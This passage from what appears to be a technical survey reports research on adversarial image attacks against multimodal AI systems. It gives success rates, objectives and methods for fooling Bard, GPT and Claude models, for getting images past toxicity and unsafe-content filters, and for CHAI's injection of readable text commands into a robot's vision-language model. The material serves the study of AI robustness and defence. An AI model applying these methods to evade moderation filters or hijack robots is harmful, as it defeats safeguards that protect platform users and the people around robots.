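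Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, pushed the image's embedding away from that of the original photograph:

maximise Σₖ ‖fₖ(x_adv) − fₖ(x)‖₂²

where each fₖ is a surrogate image encoder. This is close to NRDM, the early feature attack that rewards any large change, but it uses several encoders. One of the three was CLIP, an image-text encoder trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. The attack combined SSA with the common weakness attack (CWA), which looks for a flat maximum that several surrogates share.

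The researchers made 100 adversarial images with a budget of 16/255 and 500 iterations. They tested the images on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in September 2023 and on GPT-4V on 13 October. An attack succeeded only if the model misidentified the main object, so a wrong colour or an invented background detail didn't count.

| Model | Main object wrong | Refused to answer | Main object wrong without an attack |
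|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 4% |

The same 100 images succeeded four times as often on ERNIE Bot as on Bard. Plain SSA, with one surrogate and ten iterations, averaged a 75.6% success rate on the seven undefended networks in the 2026 benchmark. That average lies within the range for the chatbots, but Bard's operator would have greatly overestimated the attack's success by relying on it. The chatbot test also excluded minor errors that would count as successes against a classifier.

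Attacks succeeded more often with more surrogates, as they do in the laboratory. In a test on 20 images, attacks from one encoder fooled Bard 0% to 5% of the time, attacks from two encoders 10% to 15%, and attacks from all three 20%. Attacks designed to make three complete multimodal models produce a chosen sentence worked on Bard only 10% of the time. Dong, Chen and colleagues suggest that attacks on the encoder alone transfer better because image encoders resemble each other more than language models do.

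Bard also had a face filter, which rejected images of faces, and a toxicity filter, which rejected violent or pornographic images. Adversarial versions of 100 toxic images got past the toxicity filter 36% of the time. The face filter was harder to evade, letting through 4% of the images from one collection and 8% from another at the usual perturbation budget. Doubling the budget raised these rates to 7% and 38%.

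Transfer to commercial models was not always this successful. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) optimised images on the open model MiniGPT-4 to change the sentiment of a model's answers, and found the weakest transfer on GPT-4o. Even the results on open models need to be compared with results for clean images. On one version of MiniGPT-4, the share of answers with the intended negative tone rose from 5% with clean images to 35% under attack. The share with a neutral tone rose only from 69% to 86%, so a high success rate for neutral answers is weak evidence that the attack works.

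### Making a model describe another picture

More recent attacks are targeted. The attacker changes a photograph so that a model describes it as the scene in a chosen target photograph, such as a market. M-Attack (2025) does this by moving the image's embedding towards the target's on three CLIP encoders. Several attacks published in 2026 build on the same idea.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, compared these attacks with their own, O-Attack, on 24 multimodal models. They used 1,000 source photographs, a budget of 16/255 and 300 iterations. Each model described both the adversarial image and the target photograph, and a separate language model scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table shows three of the ten commercial models and the average of all ten.

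| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3 | 29.1% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 36.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 3 | 35.0% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| MPCAttack | 5 | 43.5% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 64.6% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 46.5% | 76.4% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| O-Attack | 3 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 77.1% |

Chance explains little of this, because the two weakest attacks in the comparison averaged only 2.1% and 0.6%. O-Attack's average similarity score was 0.65, so a stricter cut-off for success would lower its rate. These rates can't be compared directly with the Bard results, which counted any wrong description as a success, whether or not it resembled a chosen picture.

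A simplified version of O-Attack's objective shows how far it has moved from a classifier's loss:

maximise f(x_adv)·f(x_target) + α · [ f(x_adv)·g(c_target) − f(x_adv)·g(c_source) ]

Here f is the surrogate's image encoder, g is its text encoder and c is a caption. All embeddings have length one. The first product is the cosine similarity between the adversarial image and the target photograph. The bracket rewards an image that fits the target's caption better than its own caption. Removing the text part lowered the average success rate on six commercial models from 81.4% to 64.2%.

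O-Attack also subtracts a penalty for disagreement between surrogates and between randomly cropped copies of the image. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9 on one surrogate and 0.1 on another, while a second scores 0.5 on both. Their averages are equal, but their variances are 0.16 and 0, so the second ranks higher after the penalty. A perturbation that works moderately well on every surrogate is less likely to depend on features specific to one.

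O-Attack uses ideas similar to those behind the three older methods. It updates the image with Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of gradients, much as MI-FGSM keeps a running total. Like NAA, it uses internal layers. Nie and colleagues found that some layers just before the last resembled the target's layers more than the final ones did, so they averaged the objective over several late layers. SSA alters frequencies at random, while O-Attack crops the images and randomly switches off parts of the surrogates. Removing that random switching lowered performance by 10 points.

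Tests on open models overestimated the danger to commercial ones, particularly for the weaker attacks. M-Attack succeeded 73.9% of the time on LLaVA v1.6, an open model built on a CLIP encoder, but only 29.1% of the time on GPT-5.4, a gap of 45 points. O-Attack's rates were 95.5% and 77.2%, a gap of 18 points. The ranking of the attacks was more consistent across models, with O-Attack first on all 24.

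O-Attack's average success rate on the six commercial models fell from 81.4% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. M-Attack's was only 12.2% at the smallest budget. More reasoning didn't reliably protect the model. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. A language model that reasons at length about a picture can still be wrong if its image encoder has misrepresented the content.

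The researchers also asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. O-Attack lowered the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. This task is the closest to the marketplace filter, but a platform may combine such a model with other checks, so these figures don't measure how many images would get past a complete moderation system.

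### What a printer and a camera do to the perturbation

All of these attacks deliver an image file, so the perturbation reaches the service almost exactly as the attacker computed it. A printed picture or a real object reaches the model through a camera, and the printer, viewing angle, light and file compression each change the perturbation along the way.

A printer can't reproduce every colour, and its ink spreads slightly, which blurs fine detail. The camera blurs it further if the object appears small in the image. This blurring weakens fine-grained perturbations more than smooth ones, as does preprocessing that averages neighbouring pixels.

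Changing the camera angle moves the perturbation relative to the network's input pixels. A 2-degree rotation shifts a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 3.5 pixels. If the perturbation's sign alternates from one pixel to the next, a one-pixel shift reverses it everywhere. A pattern computed for one alignment may then have no effect, or even make the right answer more likely.

Dimmer light scales down the picture and the perturbation together. If the light halves every pixel value, a change of 16 becomes 8. The relative contrast stays the same, but camera noise and rounding to whole numbers hide more of the perturbation. Shadows and reflections add changes that vary across the object and can be far larger than 16.

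JPEG compression applies the discrete cosine transform to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step. A perturbation of ±16 at every pixel has an L2 norm of 128 within a block. If it is spread evenly over the 64 coefficients, each changes by 16, and rounding with a step of 40 returns coefficients that were near zero to zero. If the perturbation has the same sign throughout the block, the whole 128 goes into the lowest frequency, where the steps are usually smaller, and most of it remains after rounding.

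In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. Many of the photographs still fooled the network the images were made to attack. FGSM images survived better than those from iterative attacks, which the researchers attributed to iterative attacks making subtler changes. This experiment tested whether a perturbation survives a camera, while a transfer attack on a physical object also has to work on an unknown model.

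### Why physical attacks use a different optimisation

An attacker who wants a perturbation to survive a camera usually builds the camera into the optimisation. They simulate many photographs of the object, with different angles, distances and lighting, and maximise the average loss:

maximise over δ the average over t of J( t(x + δ), y )

where each t is one simulated photograph. This approach is known as expectation over transformation. It resembles SSA's average over altered copies, but the transformations have to match what a camera might really do. An attacker who also needs the result to transfer could average over 20 simulated views on each of four surrogates, which takes 80 gradient calculations per step instead of one for MI-FGSM.

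Physical attackers also tend to drop the tight limit on how much each pixel can change. They can't change the background of a scene, and a change of 16 per pixel is easily lost, so they often print a conspicuous patch or sign in any colours the printer can produce. They limit the size of the patch instead.

An attack can use camera-like transformations without being a physical attack. In one test, with adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 and tried on ConViT, adding the perspective-invariant attack's distortions raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 13.7% to 49.3%. But Liang and colleagues state that they apply the perspective changes only digitally and that the change of viewpoint is just the motivation. The result shows better transfer between networks, but it doesn't show whether a printed copy would work.

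Some attacks on robots don't use fine perturbations. *CHAI* (2025) places readable text in view of a robot's vision-language model so that the model follows it as a command. Text optimised on one set of images succeeded on new images at least 50% of the time on average for both models tested. In one application, the success rate on new images stayed close to 95% for a GPT model but fell from 92.5% to 66.5% for InternVL. *CHAI* attributes GPT's greater vulnerability to its better text recognition. Words that a camera can read don't depend on exact pixel values, so printing and distance weaken this kind of attack much less than they weaken MI-FGSM, NAA or SSA.

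### Evidence of real misuse

Researchers carried out all of the attacks described above. Mao and colleagues, for example, paid the normal fees, informed the companies and received confirmation from AWS and Baidu. Such experiments can show that an attack works on a commercial system, but not whether criminals use it. Evidence of criminal use would have to come from incident reports or operators' logs, and none of these results comes from either.

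A lack of reports would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that attackers prefer simpler tricks, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, or that nobody notices the successful attacks. If a seller gets one altered photograph past a filter, the upload looks ordinary, and an operator could easily take the wrong label for a normal mistake. Failed attempts may be easier to find, because an operator could keep refused images and check them for perturbations. In the 2023 test, Bing Chat refused 30% of the adversarial images because it detected noise in them.
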